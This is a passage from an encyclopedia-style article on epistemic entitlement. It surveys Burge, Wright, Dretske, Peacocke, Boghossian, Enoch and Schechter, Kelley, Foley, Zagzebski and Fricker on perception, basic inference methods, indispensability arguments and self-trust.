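Burge connects the entitlement to *critical reasoning*, in which people think about their beliefs and reasons as such, in order to assess them. Suppose the juror realises that he thinks the defendant guilty because she looked nervous. He decides that nervousness is poor evidence and becomes less confident. Burge's argument is roughly as follows:

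1. To reason critically, a person has to make judgments about what she believes and why.
2. If she finds that one of her own reasons is bad, this immediately gives her a reason to change her mind.
3. It could not do so if she had no warrant for her judgments about what her beliefs and reasons are.
4. People do reason critically.
5. So they have a warrant for such judgments.

Step 2 distinguishes knowing one's own mind from knowing someone else's. If the juror learns that another juror has a bad reason for her verdict, that alone does not give him a reason to change his own.

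*Burge on our privileged access to the external world* adds that, for Burge, judgments about one's own mind can play this role only if they are immune to *brute error*, which is error that occurs even though nothing is wrong with the thinker. Perception is open to brute error, since a person with perfect eyesight can mistake a wax apple for a real one. Burge thinks that when someone is wrong about her own beliefs, some capacity must have malfunctioned or she must have misused it.

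A sceptic could deny step 4 and say that people only seem to reason critically. Arguing for this would be awkward, though, because he would be asking others to examine their beliefs. A more practical worry is that people often misidentify their reasons. The juror may sincerely say that the defendant's nervousness convinced him when her accent did. Burge can call this a malfunction, but if such malfunctions are common, an entitlement to judgments about one's reasons will not be much use in practice. His argument is more convincing about what the juror believes than about why he believes it.

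In lectures published in 2011, Burge said that critical reasoning is not the whole explanation. He added that self-knowledge uses capacities, including preservative memory, that keep a thought the same when a person makes a judgment about it.

### Perception and normal conditions

Burge gave his account of perception in *Perceptual Entitlement* (2003) and returned to it in a book-length essay in 2020. Graham and Pedersen find two arguments in his work for the view that perceptual beliefs do not need reasons.

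Burge thinks that the content of perception is more like a map than a sentence. If he is right and reasons have to be propositions, then seeing an apple is not a reason for believing that there is an apple. Many philosophers think it is a reason, because they call anything a reason if it makes a belief reasonable.

The other argument is that young children, and probably some animals, have warranted perceptual beliefs although they have no reasons for them. Demanding reasons would "hyper-intellectualize" perception. John McDowell grants something like this for children and animals, but holds that adults have a different kind of perceptual knowledge, which does involve reasons. An adult can easily think "I see that there is an apple". Burge replies that she can use this thought as a reason only if she can argue from it and respond to challenges, and he doubts that every adult can do so for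 every perceptual belief. Graham and Pedersen point out that the thought itself needs a warrant, and that this warrant does not come from reasons either. Their reply seems better because it applies however good adults are at arguing.

If reasons do not make it right to believe what one sees, something else must. Burge's positive account goes roughly as follows:

1. The function of a perceptual system is to represent the environment accurately. This is different from helping the animal to survive. An animal that saw a hawk in every shadow might live a long time, but its perception would be poor.
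2. What a perceptual state represents depends partly on its history. A certain visual state represents roundness because the perceiver, or her ancestors, interacted with round things. Burge calls this view *anti-individualism*, because facts about the individual alone do not settle what her states represent.
3. Some types of perceptual state are reliably accurate in the environment in which they acquired their content. Burge calls this the normal environment.
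4. If a person's perceptual system is working properly, and a state of such a type leads to a belief in the usual way, she is entitled to the belief unless she has reason to doubt it.

The normal environment need not be the one the person is in now. Suppose someone is looking at an apple, and a moment later, without noticing any change, she becomes a brain in a vat whose experiences come from a computer. She still believes there is an apple in front of her, but this is now false, and her perceptual system has become thoroughly unreliable. Burge holds that she is still entitled to the belief, because her perceptual state belongs to a type that is reliable in the normal environment.

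This fits the common intuition that she is no less rational than she was a moment before. But it is not obvious why accuracy in one environment should support beliefs in another. An accurate tide table for Dover is no guide to the tides in Boston. The woman cannot tell that she has moved, so nobody could blame her for believing that the apple is there. Some philosophers would say that she is blameless but has lost the kind of warrant that contributes to knowledge.

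It is also unclear how much of perceptual warrant anti-individualism can explain. The animal's "hawk" state might represent hawks because of the few real hawks its ancestors met, even if most occurrences of the state were false alarms. So a state's history can give it content without making it reliable, and reliability has to be a further condition. *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement*, by Silins, considers several ways of using anti-individualism to explain perceptual warrant and ends by favouring accounts that give consciousness a larger role. Burge does not think consciousness is necessary. He allows that a person could have warranted beliefs from perceptions she could never become conscious of. This would be an extreme version of blindsight, in which people with certain kinds of brain damage respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

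### Burge and Wright compared

Under Burge's conditions, the crystal-gazer clearly has no entitlement, even if nobody has ever tested her predictions, because she has no capacity with the function of representing the future and no history of accurate contact with it. Whether other people's perception meets the conditions depends on facts about their eyes and their history, which they can find out only by using their eyes. Burge accepts this because his aim is different from Wright's.

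| | Burge | Wright |
|---|---|---|
| What is one entitled to? | To rely on a capacity and hold the beliefs it produces | To trust a proposition that an inquiry or decision presupposes |
| What grounds the entitlement? | Mainly the proper working of a capacity that is reliable in normal conditions | The need to take some things for granted, or the advantage of doing so, when there is no sufficient reason for doubt |
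| Can reflection reveal it? | It can reveal the general conditions, but not whether a given person meets them | Yes, philosophical reflection should be enough |
| Is it meant to answer the sceptic? | No, it assumes that people have warrants and explains what they consist in | Yes |

Wright points out that nobody has to earn either kind of entitlement. The two seem compatible, because a child could have both Burge's entitlement to believe what she sees and Wright's entitlement to trust that her eyes are working.

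According to Graham and Pedersen, Wright accepts that people know there is an external world, if knowing something means reaching it by a reliable method in good conditions. But he thinks the sceptic can still ask what right people have to claim that conditions are good. Burge does not try to answer this question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may need to say more, because of closure. If a person is entitled to believe that she has hands, she can deduce that she is not a handless brain in a vat. This seems much too easy a way to get a warrant for that conclusion.

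### Dretske and Peacocke

In a 2000 article, Fred Dretske agreed that a person can have an epistemic right to a belief without being able to defend it. But he thought that a brain in a vat has the same rights as someone with the same experiences in the ordinary world, so he could not base these rights on reliability. He based them instead on the immediacy and irresistibility of some beliefs: "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject." He argued that it makes no sense to say someone ought not to believe what she cannot help believing. Dretske restricted this right to beliefs that a responsible person could not avoid in the circumstances. Someone with good evidence that she is looking at a poster of a computer screen has no right to believe that it is a real screen, even if she can't help it, just as a drunk driver who cannot stop in time has no right to hit a pedestrian. Michael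 Williams objected that if evidence can take the right away, then a person whose belief is challenged must be able to defend it. A more basic difficulty is that being unable to resist a belief seems to excuse it without making it more likely to be true.

In *The Realm of Reason* (2004), Christopher Peacocke holds that a person is entitled to move from one mental state to another only if the move tends to lead to truth and the nature of those states and their contents explains why. Reliability alone is not enough. If a man judges that the St. Louis Cardinals won that day whenever he sees a cardinal, and by coincidence he is always right, his judgments are reliable but irrational. An experience of something as round meets Peacocke's condition, because when all is well the thing's roundness causes the experience. Seeing someone as a soldier does not, because it also depends on knowing how soldiers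 dress. Peacocke then argues a priori that experiences like that of roundness are mostly correct. Having them is a complex phenomenon, good explanations reduce complexity, and the explanation that does this best is that natural selection produced a system for representing the world accurately. Ralph Wedgwood objects that, if this argument worked, Darwin could have learned that he had evolved by natural selection just by reflecting on his own experiences.

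### Modus ponens and the concept "if"

Peacocke's idea that the contents of thoughts can explain why it is rational to move between them may also help with logic. Someone who defends the rule "P; if P then Q; therefore Q", called *modus ponens*, ends up using it in the defence. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that adding the rule as a premise does not help. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts "P" and "if P then Q" but will not accept Q. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, "if P is true and 'if P then Q' is true, then Q is true". The tortoise still refuses to conclude Q, because he would have to use modus ponens to get there from the three premises. At some point a thinker has to make the inference without another premise to justify it.

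In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Paul Boghossian tried to explain why we may trust our basic reasoning without evidence that it is reliable. He did not think that reliability alone was enough to justify an inference. Someone who jumped straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem would be making an inference that can never go wrong, but without a proof he would have no right to make it. Boghossian proposed that modus ponens is different because using it is part of having the concept "if". A person who accepts "if it rains, the match is off", sees that it is raining, and has no inclination to conclude that the match is off does not seem to understand "if". So nobody could acquire the concept first and then check that the rule is valid before using it. Boghossian concluded that a thinker may blamelessly use the rule "blindly", meaning without any justification for it that she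 could find by reflection.

A well-known example from the logician Arthur Prior raises a problem for this proposal. In 1960 he introduced the word "tonk", which has two rules. From any statement A one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" one may infer B. So from "snow is white" one may infer "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that "the moon is made of cheese". If a thinker may use any rule that is part of having a concept, then anyone who has the concept "tonk" may believe anything.

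Perhaps "tonk" expresses no concept, since no meaning could make both of its rules valid. But this reply doesn't cover every bad concept. Michael Dummett's example was "Boche", an old term of abuse. People who used it inferred that a German was a Boche, and that a Boche was cruel. They seem to have been expressing thoughts, but the concept did not entitle them to conclude that Germans are cruel.

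Boghossian therefore limited his claim to concepts that are not defective. He counted a concept as defective if it commits its users to something that they could have left open by using a conditional. For example, chemists who were unsure whether phlogiston existed could say, "If there is a substance that burning things release, it is phlogiston," instead of assuming that it did. Nobody can treat "if" in this way, because one would need "if" to state the cautious version. This separates "if" from "Boche" and shows that people need "if" to be cautious, but it does not show that modus ponens leads from truths to truths.

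Timothy Williamson, replying to Boghossian in the same symposium, denied that understanding "if" requires accepting modus ponens. He pointed to the American logician Vann McGee, who published an apparent counterexample to the rule in 1985. Before the US presidential election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to accept both of these premises:

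1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But anyone who had seen the polls would have expected Carter to win if Reagan didn't. Many logicians think McGee was wrong about this case, but that doesn't matter for Williamson's purposes, because McGee obviously understood the word "if".

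One could reply that having the concept requires using the rule only in simple cases, which McGee did not question, or that a person who rejects the rule in theory still has an underlying disposition to follow it. But another logician might have a mistaken theory that led her to reject some of the simple cases too, and with enough practice she might lose the disposition. She could still use "if" in conversation, follow what other people said with it, and argue with them about conditionals, so it would be strange to insist that she had stopped understanding the word. Using modus ponens therefore seems more likely to be a normal sign of understanding "if" than a requirement for it. Even if Boghossian is right about "if", some basic methods, such as inferring the best explanation of the evidence, do not seem to be part of having any particular concept.

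## Methods that unavoidable projects depend on

A driver finds that her car won't start and remembers that she left the headlights on all night. She concludes that the battery is flat. Nothing she knows entails this, but it explains the facts better than anything else she can think of. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *inference to the best explanation*. It is probably a basic method, meaning that people use it directly rather than by using some other method.

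A second driver ranks the possible explanations just as she does but always believes the third-worst. He concludes that a neighbour crept in overnight and swapped the engine for a replica. He is clearly irrational, and David Enoch and Joshua Schechter ask why in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* (2008). One could answer that justification has to stop somewhere, and that it stops at methods like hers and not at methods like his. Enoch and Schechter agree that the first driver does not need to be able to justify her method, but they find it implausible that nothing explains why she may use her method and he may not use his. They also want the explanation to show what is good about her method, since justifications in etiquette come to an end too, yet a rational person may not care about etiquette.

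An obvious suggestion is that she may use her method because she has good reason to believe that it is reliable. This is the right account of thermometers. As Schechter, in *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods*, notes, a person may rely on a thermometer only if she has independent reason to think it reliable, and testing it against itself does not count. But this faces Burge's objection that young children do not have such reasons, and also Alston's regress, since the belief that the method is reliable would need a justification too. Schechter shows that the problem does not depend on how many beliefs a human mind can hold. Suppose that:

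1. a method is justified because the thinker has a justified belief that it is reliable; and
2. a belief is justified because a justified method produced it.

Even an infinite mind would then find nothing that explains why any of its methods or beliefs was justified in the first place. Schechter keeps the second claim and restricts the first to non-basic methods. He thinks people find the first claim attractive because they generalise from thermometers.

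### What a required project needs

Enoch and Schechter start from Reichenbach's blind man, who follows the trail because he has no other hope of getting out of the mountains. They propose that a person is justified in using a method as basic if there is a project that she is rationally required to engage in, and:

1. she can succeed in the project by using the method; and
2. she cannot succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

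A method is *effective* if she can succeed by using it. The second condition is therefore that if any method would work, this one would, though others may work too.

"Can" and "cannot" refer to what people are able to do in circumstances reasonably close to their own, given how their minds and bodies work. Remote possibilities don't count, whether that mystical contemplation instantly explains everything or that an eagle would rescue the blind man if he jumped up and down three times. A project succeeds if it achieves enough of its aims to be worthwhile, so a person can succeed in explaining the world without explaining everything.

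The argument for inference to the best explanation goes as follows:

1. People are rationally required to try to make sense of the world around them.
2. They can do this reasonably well by inferring the best explanation.
3. If inferring the best explanation did not work, closely related methods would presumably fail too, and people have nothing else to try.
4. So people are justified in inferring the best explanation, even without a prior reason to believe that it works.

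The man who believes the third-worst explanation fails the first condition because he could not make sense of the world that way. For example, he would not be able to get his car started.

Enoch and Schechter give a similar defence of modus ponens. Suppose a woman plans to take the bus if it rains. To carry out her plan, she has to see that it is raining and conclude that she should take the bus. If such inferences did not work, nobody could plan for contingencies. By contrast, no plan depends on the fallacious inference "If it rains, I take the bus; I am taking the bus; so it is raining". This defence does not require that everyone who understands "if" accepts modus ponens, so Williamson's objection to Boghossian does not affect it. Enoch and Schechter also apply their account to perception, which people need to find their way around, and to moral and other normative intuitions, which they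 need to decide what to do.

### Why the project must be required and the method basic

If only one method could make a project succeed, a person can reasonably either use the method or give up the project. Someone who learns that only dice could help him predict the races at Newmarket should probably give up predicting races. But giving up trying to understand one's surroundings would not be rational. Enoch and Schechter call a project "required" when a person rationally ought to engage in it, given her constitution and general abilities. Their other examples are deliberating about what to do, planning for the future and evaluating one's own thinking. They do not explain this "ought" in more basic terms, and suspect that nobody can.

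They leave open whether a project is also required if people cannot stop engaging in it. Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, give a reason to think it is not. Someone could design creatures who could not stop pursuing a worthless project, and it is hard to see why this would justify whatever beliefs the project needed. The same example is also a problem for Dretske's appeal to irresistible beliefs.

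The account covers only basic methods because people can check the others. Using an untested thermometer, for example, is irresponsible when one could find out whether it works. Nobody can check a basic method by consulting a more basic one, so demanding such a check would be unreasonable.

The justification is also only *prima facie*, so a defeater can remove it. Enoch and Schechter do not say in detail what would count as a defeater. They even leave open whether someone who justifiably believes that inference to the best explanation is unreliable would lose the justification for using it.

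Unlike Wright, they do not ask anyone to trust a proposition such as "nature is uniform". The driver only has to use her method. This lets them distinguish good circular arguments from bad ones. Someone could argue that inference to the best explanation is reliable because its reliability best explains its success so far. She uses the method to defend the method, but she may learn something from the argument if she was already justified in using it. An astrologer who consults the stars about astrology lacks that prior justification because no required project depends on astrology, which answers Alston's worry about crystal-gazers. Schechter later added that such a circular argument does not work as a defence of the rule itself, as opposed to the belief that the rule is reliable.

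### Four objections

Enoch and Schechter's account seems to show only that certain methods are useful, not that anyone should believe the conclusions they lead to. A large bribe can make almost any belief useful. They reply that the driver believes her battery is flat because this best explains why the car won't start, not because of their account. Their account is a theorist's explanation of why she may reason this way. They add that a responsible thinker has to care about required projects but can ignore a bribe.

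But a threat can make a method necessary. Suppose a powerful prankster will scramble a woman's senses unless she forms beliefs by reading tea leaves, so she has to read them to understand the world. If she starts because of the threat, the method is not basic for her, since she reasoned her way into using it. If she was already using it as a basic method, Enoch and Schechter say that it still doesn't help her explain anything. It only keeps the prankster from interfering while she uses other methods to explain things. A harder case involves a jealous god who sends true explanations to people who practise mystical contemplation, and sabotages anyone who infers the best explanation instead. Enoch and Schechter think the verdict depends on the details. If contemplation in the god's world works like a kind of perception, people there may be justified in relying on it. If a clear counterexample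 remains, they are willing to accept the odd result.

Another objection is that a woman deceived by an evil demon, like Burge's brain in a vat, seems no less rational than anyone else, yet she fails the first condition if she could not explain the world successfully in any circumstances close to her own. Enoch and Schechter point out that the method only has to work in some close enough circumstances, not in her actual ones. They admit that the problem remains, but argue that any plausible theory will have a similar one, because a theory on which reflection alone could reveal everything relevant to justification leads back to the regress.

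Schechter later questioned how far we can rely on such cases. He imagines someone whose unconscious wish that something is true causes a hallucination that it is true. The person's belief seems justified when Schechter imagines being that person, but it seems to be wishful thinking when he considers the person from outside. He also considers two rival theories. On one, people are allowed to use a basic method because it belongs to a properly functioning faculty, and on the other, because using it is a skilled performance. Both theories depend on facts about the world that a thinker may be unable to detect. For example, an archer who is skilled on Earth would not be skilled on Mars. So these theories do not straightforwardly avoid the problem either.

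Reichenbach's defence of induction had a different problem, because it supported infinitely many rival inductive rules equally well. Enoch and Schechter divide the rivals of inference to the best explanation into two groups. Some rank explanations slightly differently, and they do not mind if people would be justified in using these too. The others are as crazy as believing the third-worst explanation, and could not succeed. Refuting the account would require a method that is crazy enough to be clearly unjustified but sensible enough to work, and they conjecture that there is none.

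A candidate comes from Goodman's word "grue". Imagine a woman who prefers explanations in terms of grue to those in terms of green. She explains everything she examines before 2100 about as well as other people do, but expects emeralds first examined after that to be blue. If she dies in 2090, her method will have worked well for her. Enoch and Schechter could reply that some further method, such as favouring the classifications that come naturally to us, defeats her justification. This would explain why most people should not reason like her, but it is less helpful if grue comes naturally to her.

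The fourth objection Enoch and Schechter consider concerns a community that uses "counter-induction": the more often its members have seen something happen, the less they expect it to happen again. Their whole way of thinking depends on this method, so perhaps they cannot succeed in predicting anything if it fails. This might seem to make them as justified as everyone else. Enoch and Schechter reply that it does not, because the community cannot succeed by using counter-induction either. Which methods are justified can still vary harmlessly. For example, creatures with different sense organs may rely on the senses they have.

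### From needing a method to believing in moral facts

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch used this account to defend what he calls robust realism, the view that there are facts about what we ought to do that do not depend on anyone's psychology and cannot be reduced to facts of any other kind. Such facts do not seem to explain anything in science, so inference to the best explanation gives no reason to believe in them. Enoch argued that people have to believe in these moral facts to deliberate, and that this need can justify the belief if the need to explain things can justify belief in electrons.

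McPherson and Plunkett object that justifying a belief requires a connection with truth. They imagine Hallie, who has taken a drug that lets her choose her beliefs. A demon who sings horribly will torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. She has an overwhelming moral reason to believe this, but the belief would not be epistemically justified. McPherson and Plunkett conclude that a theory of why a basic method justifies beliefs has to mention some positive connection between the method and the truth of those beliefs. They call this constraint *Truth-Directedness*. A method's reliability would not be enough to satisfy it if that reliability played no part in the explanation.

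They support the objection with three cases:

- Sally and an artificial thinker called Sparky have the same evidence, memories and powers of reasoning, and draw the same moral conclusions. But Sparky cannot deliberate about what to do. On Enoch's account, Sally has a justification for believing in moral facts that Sparky lacks.
- A demon switches off Declan's ability to deliberate for a while without his noticing. His justification for believing in moral facts seems to come and go with the switch.
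- Marjorie has strong but misleading evidence that scientists stop her decisions from affecting what she does. Since deliberation would be pointless if this were true, Enoch's account gives her some reason to think it false, apart from any evidence about the scientists.

Marjorie's case is the most damaging because whether her decisions move her body is an ordinary question of cause and effect. Wanting and needing the answer to be yes doesn't help her find out whether it is.

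McPherson and Plunkett also ask why reading tea leaves does not justify beliefs about one's fate. The leaves have nothing to do with anyone's fate, which is a much better explanation than the fact that no required project depends on them.

Enoch and Schechter anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that nobody counts as a successful explainer if all her beliefs are obviously wrong, so success requires some truth. Their second condition therefore amounts to saying that if people can find true explanations, they can find them by inferring the best explanation. McPherson and Plunkett allow that indispensability to an epistemic project, such as explanation, could satisfy their constraint. Their objection therefore doesn't undermine the car driver's method, provided that the account appeals to her need for true explanations. It is much stronger against Enoch's use of deliberation,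 because giving up a belief can take away someone's reason to deliberate even if the belief is false.

Alex Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, grants the general account of methods but argues that Enoch cannot get from it to moral facts. Belief in electrons relies on the claims that people have to infer the best explanation in order to explain anything, and that the best explanations mention electrons. The argument for moral facts would work the same way only if people had to infer "there are moral facts" from "deliberation presupposes that there are moral facts" in order to deliberate. But nobody deliberates like that. A woman choosing between two jobs thinks about the salaries and how far she would be from her parents. She might make that inference if she were doing philosophy, which she is not rationally required to do.

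She does have to use ordinary reasoning about what matters and what she should do. Worsnip notes that the general account might then justify many of her conclusions, such as that she ought to live near her parents. This would be interesting, but it would not help Enoch much, because many philosophers who reject robust realism already think such beliefs are justified.

### Kelley and the needs of inquiry

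In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Mikayla Kelley tries to restore the connection with truth by changing which projects count. ("Zetetic" means having to do with inquiry.) On her account, a basic method justifies beliefs if it is indispensable to a project that is part of being a successful inquirer, for creatures like us. She assumes that inquiry aims at truth, so a successful inquirer reaches the truth often enough.

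Kelley argues that this restriction does not exclude practical deliberation, because deliberation is part of at least one common and important kind of inquiry. Someone who wants to know where she can buy lion's mane mushrooms near her home has to decide whether to try the farmers' market, how to get there, and what to do if an accident blocks the road. Inquiry of this kind would probably fail without deliberation. Eating and sleeping also make inquiry possible, but they are not part of it. Enoch and Schechter considered restricting their account to epistemic projects but decided against it, partly because people also rely on normative intuitions to decide what to do. If Kelley is right, the restriction does not exclude methods that deliberation needs.

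Her version compares with the original as follows:

| Objection | Enoch and Schechter | Kelley |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy methods would qualify | Met for third-worst explanations, less clearly for grue | Much the same |
| A deceived thinker is justified too | Partly met, at the cost of some odd results | Met, because the standard is a successful inquirer with similar capacities, who is not deceived |
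| Usefulness is not a connection with truth | Met for explanation, doubtful for deliberation | Met in form, since the projects serve true belief |
| Needing moral facts is not a method of finding them (against Enoch's later argument) | Does not arise for methods alone | Met only if believing what deliberation presupposes counts as a method |

Kelley realises that not every connection with truth will do, since a theory that required justified methods to be unreliable would also connect them with truth in a sense. She therefore adds that the connection must give some reason to think the method reliable, and argues that hers does. If a method that inquiry depends on were unreliable, people would usually notice and stop relying on it, and there would be few successful inquirers. But there are many, so such methods are probably reliable.

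The weak point is the claim that people would notice an unreliable method. Someone who misjudges distances finds out when she walks into things, but if a basic method were wrong in a way no other method could detect, people would keep using it and think their inquiries were succeeding. Kelley allows for exceptions of this kind, but they may be common among basic methods. A sceptic would also reject her further premise that many people inquire successfully, although she is not trying to convince sceptics.

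A related problem concerns trade-offs. An inquirer might depend on a method that usually gives false results but keeps a larger, mostly successful inquiry going. Kelley's account would count those false results as *prima facie* justified. She acknowledges this but sets it aside on the grounds that many other theories of justification have the same problem.

Kelley thinks that McPherson and Plunkett's three cases lose their force once we see how much inquiry depends on deliberation. This is doubtful in the case of Sparky, who receives all of Sally's evidence without having to decide where to look. Deliberation is therefore not part of successful inquiry for a thinker like him, though it is for Sally. So Kelley's account, like Enoch's, seems to imply that Sally has a justification for believing in moral facts that Sparky lacks, although they have the same evidence and reason about it in the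 same way.

Kelley answers Worsnip that a commitment can be indispensable even if people could deliberate without it, as long as giving it up would remove much of their reason to deliberate. This makes it easier to claim that deliberation needs a belief in moral facts, but Worsnip was willing to grant that. He asked what method produces the belief. Kelley refers to "the belief-forming method which outputs our commitments in practical deliberation", which sounds more like a description of the desired results than a way of reaching them. Enoch and Schechter themselves say that a list of beliefs to adopt is not a genuine method.

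## From trusting oneself to trusting other people

The driver whose car won't start can infer that her battery is flat without thinking about her own reasoning. If she does think about it, she may realise that she could not defend her reasoning without using it. Several philosophers say that she should then trust her own mind, and some add that anyone who trusts herself is committed to trusting other people too.

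### Opinions that withstand one's own criticism

The American philosopher Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), argues that no theory can remove the need for self-trust. Donald Davidson, for example, held that most of our beliefs must be true, because in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever causes it. Foley replies that Davidson needed intricate reasoning to reach this conclusion, so the argument cannot reassure someone who doubts her own reasoning. Foley also rejects the charge that sceptics contradict themselves by using the faculties they question. A sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that our faculties are reliable, then try to show that careful use of them produces evidence that they are unreliable.

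Since no outside guarantee is available, Foley asks whether an inquirer's opinions would withstand her own criticism, given that she wants her beliefs to be accurate and comprehensive. Suppose a man believes that his neighbour stole his bicycle. If he realises on reflection that his only reason is that he has never liked the neighbour, the belief fails by his own standards. If he could reflect for as long as he wanted and find nothing to object to, the belief would be rational in Foley's sense.

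Foley accepts that a brain in a vat could pass this test. The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, thinks he worries too little about people who fail it. Foley discusses experiments in which people commit fallacies, and concludes that they can learn to do better. But reflection might also raise doubts that learning would not remove.

Fricker adds that a person has to use her faculties to take the test, so she needs some right to use them before she has passed it. She finds in Foley an implicit argument that using them cannot be wrong, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible and people cannot form beliefs without using their faculties. Fricker admits that this permission is weak. It means only that using our faculties is not forbidden, and gives no positive reason to think well of them.

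### Being worthy of one's own trust

Keith Lehrer tried to say something more positive. In *Self-Trust*, Lehrer (1997) calls self-trust the keystone on which reason, knowledge and wisdom rest. Engel (2012), in *Trust and the doxastic family*, explains that Lehrer distinguishes believing something from accepting it. Beliefs can arise without any weighing of evidence, whereas to accept something, in Lehrer's sense, is to endorse it after evaluating it, with the aim of getting the truth and avoiding error. A racist juror may accept that a black defendant is innocent while still believing that he is guilty. Lehrer's argument is then short:

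1. I accept that P, with the aim of accepting what is true.
2. So I am trustworthy in accepting that P.
3. So I am reasonable in accepting that P.

Engel asks how the second step is supposed to follow from the first. A student can try her hardest to get her sums right and still get most of them wrong. Lehrer relies on a general principle, "I am trustworthy in what I accept with the aim of truth", which also applies to itself. If I accept the principle with that aim, it implies that I am trustworthy in accepting it.

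Lehrer is happy with this loop, but a crystal-gazer could accept the same principle about herself, and it would support itself just as well. Lehrer's definition of knowledge requires that what she accepts be true and that nothing defeat her justification for it, so she might still lack knowledge, but she cannot use the loop to find out whether she deserves her own trust.

Linda Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, starts from the desire to figure out how the world is. Virtually everyone has this desire and believes that it can be satisfied. Even sceptics have it, since scepticism would otherwise have no point. A reflective person eventually notices that she can't show her faculties are reliable without relying on them. To go on believing that she can reach the truth, she then needs the same confidence in her faculties that a non-circular proof would have given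 her. Zagzebski calls this confidence self-trust, and thinks it consists of assuming that one's faculties are generally reliable and relying on them.

She includes many emotions among these faculties. People often fear things too much, for example, but an exaggerated response is usually still the right kind of response. She admits that the evidence for trusting emotions is less consistent than the evidence for trusting perception.

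It is not obvious that a person should keep a belief just because it is natural and she needs self-trust to keep it. In a later article, *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), Zagzebski replies, in effect, that no reason could be available here. She calls people *conscientious* when they use their faculties as well as they can to get the truth, and holds that a reason for a belief just is something that a conscientious person sees as indicating its truth. Without self-trust, nobody has any ground for thinking that such reasons indicate the truth, so self-trust has to come before them.

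This does not permit people to believe whatever they like. Zagzebski considers a father who cannot accept that his son has died in a war, despite overwhelming evidence. He could make his beliefs consistent by rejecting every report. But he would have to keep inventing reasons to distrust sources he has always trusted, and he would be trying to protect his belief, not find out whether it is true.

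### The argument from consistency

People get a large share of their opinions from others, often from strangers. There are several views about when this is rational. Foley distinguishes egotists, egoists and universalists, and Zagzebski divides the egoists into two groups:

| Position | When another person's opinion counts |
|---|---|
| Egotism (Zagzebski's "extreme egoism") | Never, unless he can demonstrate that it is true |
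| Strong egoism | She may rely on it if she has evidence that he is reliable, but she doesn't have to |
| Weak egoism | She has to take it into account if she has evidence that he is reliable |
| Universalism | By default, unless she has a specific reason to doubt it |

Fricker understands Foley's universalism as the claim that someone else's opinion is enough to justify full belief when nothing counts against it. Foley and Zagzebski both think that a person who trusts herself is under pressure to trust others in this way. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

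1. I trust my own faculties, although I have no non-circular evidence that they are reliable.
2. By using them, I discover that other people have much the same faculties, and that many of my opinions came from other people.
3. I have no reason to think that I am generally more reliable than they are.
4. It is inconsistent to trust one source and not another that is similar in all relevant respects.
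5. So I should trust other people's opinions by default.

Foley does not claim that this holds in every possible world. A person might have discovered that she was surrounded by creatures with minds quite different from her own.

Zagzebski rejects the part of step 2 that concerns where opinions come from. Even if 90% of my beliefs came from one group, and most of those beliefs are true, the group could be unreliable, because it might have passed on only its better beliefs. Some excellent schoolteachers, for example, have absurd opinions about everything except what they teach. She therefore relies instead on the similarity of people's faculties.

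She also notices a gap at the end of the argument, since someone could assume that other people are reliable and still choose not to rely on them. Zagzebski replies that this person rejects a vast number of truths just because they come from other people's faculties, and so must value her own faculties more than the truth. Someone who does care about the truth will trust herself when she is being conscientious, before she has evidence that conscientiousness works. Consistency then requires her to trust others who are equally conscientious and well placed.

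Foley thinks that trust in one's present opinions can also help explain how far to trust one's past and future ones. Suppose a woman finds a note in her own handwriting that says the water from the old well is unsafe. She has forgotten why she wrote it, but her younger self had much the same faculties, so by the reasoning above she should believe the note unless she has a reason not to. People seldom know what they will think in the future, but if she learns that everyone who reads a certain report ends up convinced by it, she has some reason to agree with it now. Default trust has exceptions here too. She may know that after four glasses of wine she will believe she is safe to drive, but this gives her no reason to believe it.

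### Fricker's reply

Fricker agrees that people have to trust themselves but denies that consistency takes them any further. She separates two versions of the argument.

In one version, a person believes that her faculties are reliable and infers that other people's similar faculties are reliable too. Fricker accepts this inference, but points out that it depends on what makes the person reliable. If a woman knows chemistry because her school taught it well, she can trust a former classmate about chemistry. Ordinary human faculties make nearly everyone reliable about dull matters, such as whether there is a table in the room, but people rarely tell one another such things. They want to know which laptop is the best value, or what happened at an important meeting. Answering these questions reliably takes care, expertise or having been there, and we learn by observation who meets the requirement.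 Often we don't compare the other person with ourselves at all. A patient trusts her doctor because the doctor went to an excellent medical school.

In the other version, a person relies on her faculties without having an opinion about whether they are reliable, and the argument is that she must treat similar faculties in the same way. Fricker imagines someone who flees a predator by crossing a rotten-looking bridge because it is her only way out. If she survives, she can consistently refuse to cross other rotten-looking bridges. Similarly, a person cannot avoid relying on her own faculties, but she can often avoid relying on other people's.

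Fricker suspects that moral feelings make the argument look better than it is. A teacher who punishes one child for stealing from the stationery cupboard must in fairness punish the others who stole from it. But nobody minds if a person accepts a chocolate on Monday and refuses one on Tuesday. Treating like cases alike matters when we owe someone equal treatment. Perhaps we owe other people the respect we give ourselves, but Fricker thinks this is a reason to listen carefully to them, and cannot be a reason to believe them.

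The comparison with the bridge works best if self-trust is a desperate gamble, but for Zagzebski it is more like confidence. If the woman had been confident that the first bridge would hold, it would be strange for her to have no confidence in another that she knew was just like it. This, however, brings back the version of the argument that starts from a belief, whose success depends on how similar the two cases are. Zagzebski answers that the similarity lies in being conscientious and well placed, and that people have to find out by observation who is. So she and Fricker may be closer than they seem. They still disagree about whether, once I can see that a stranger is as careful and well placed as I am, I also need evidence that such people tend to be right, which I did not need in my own case.

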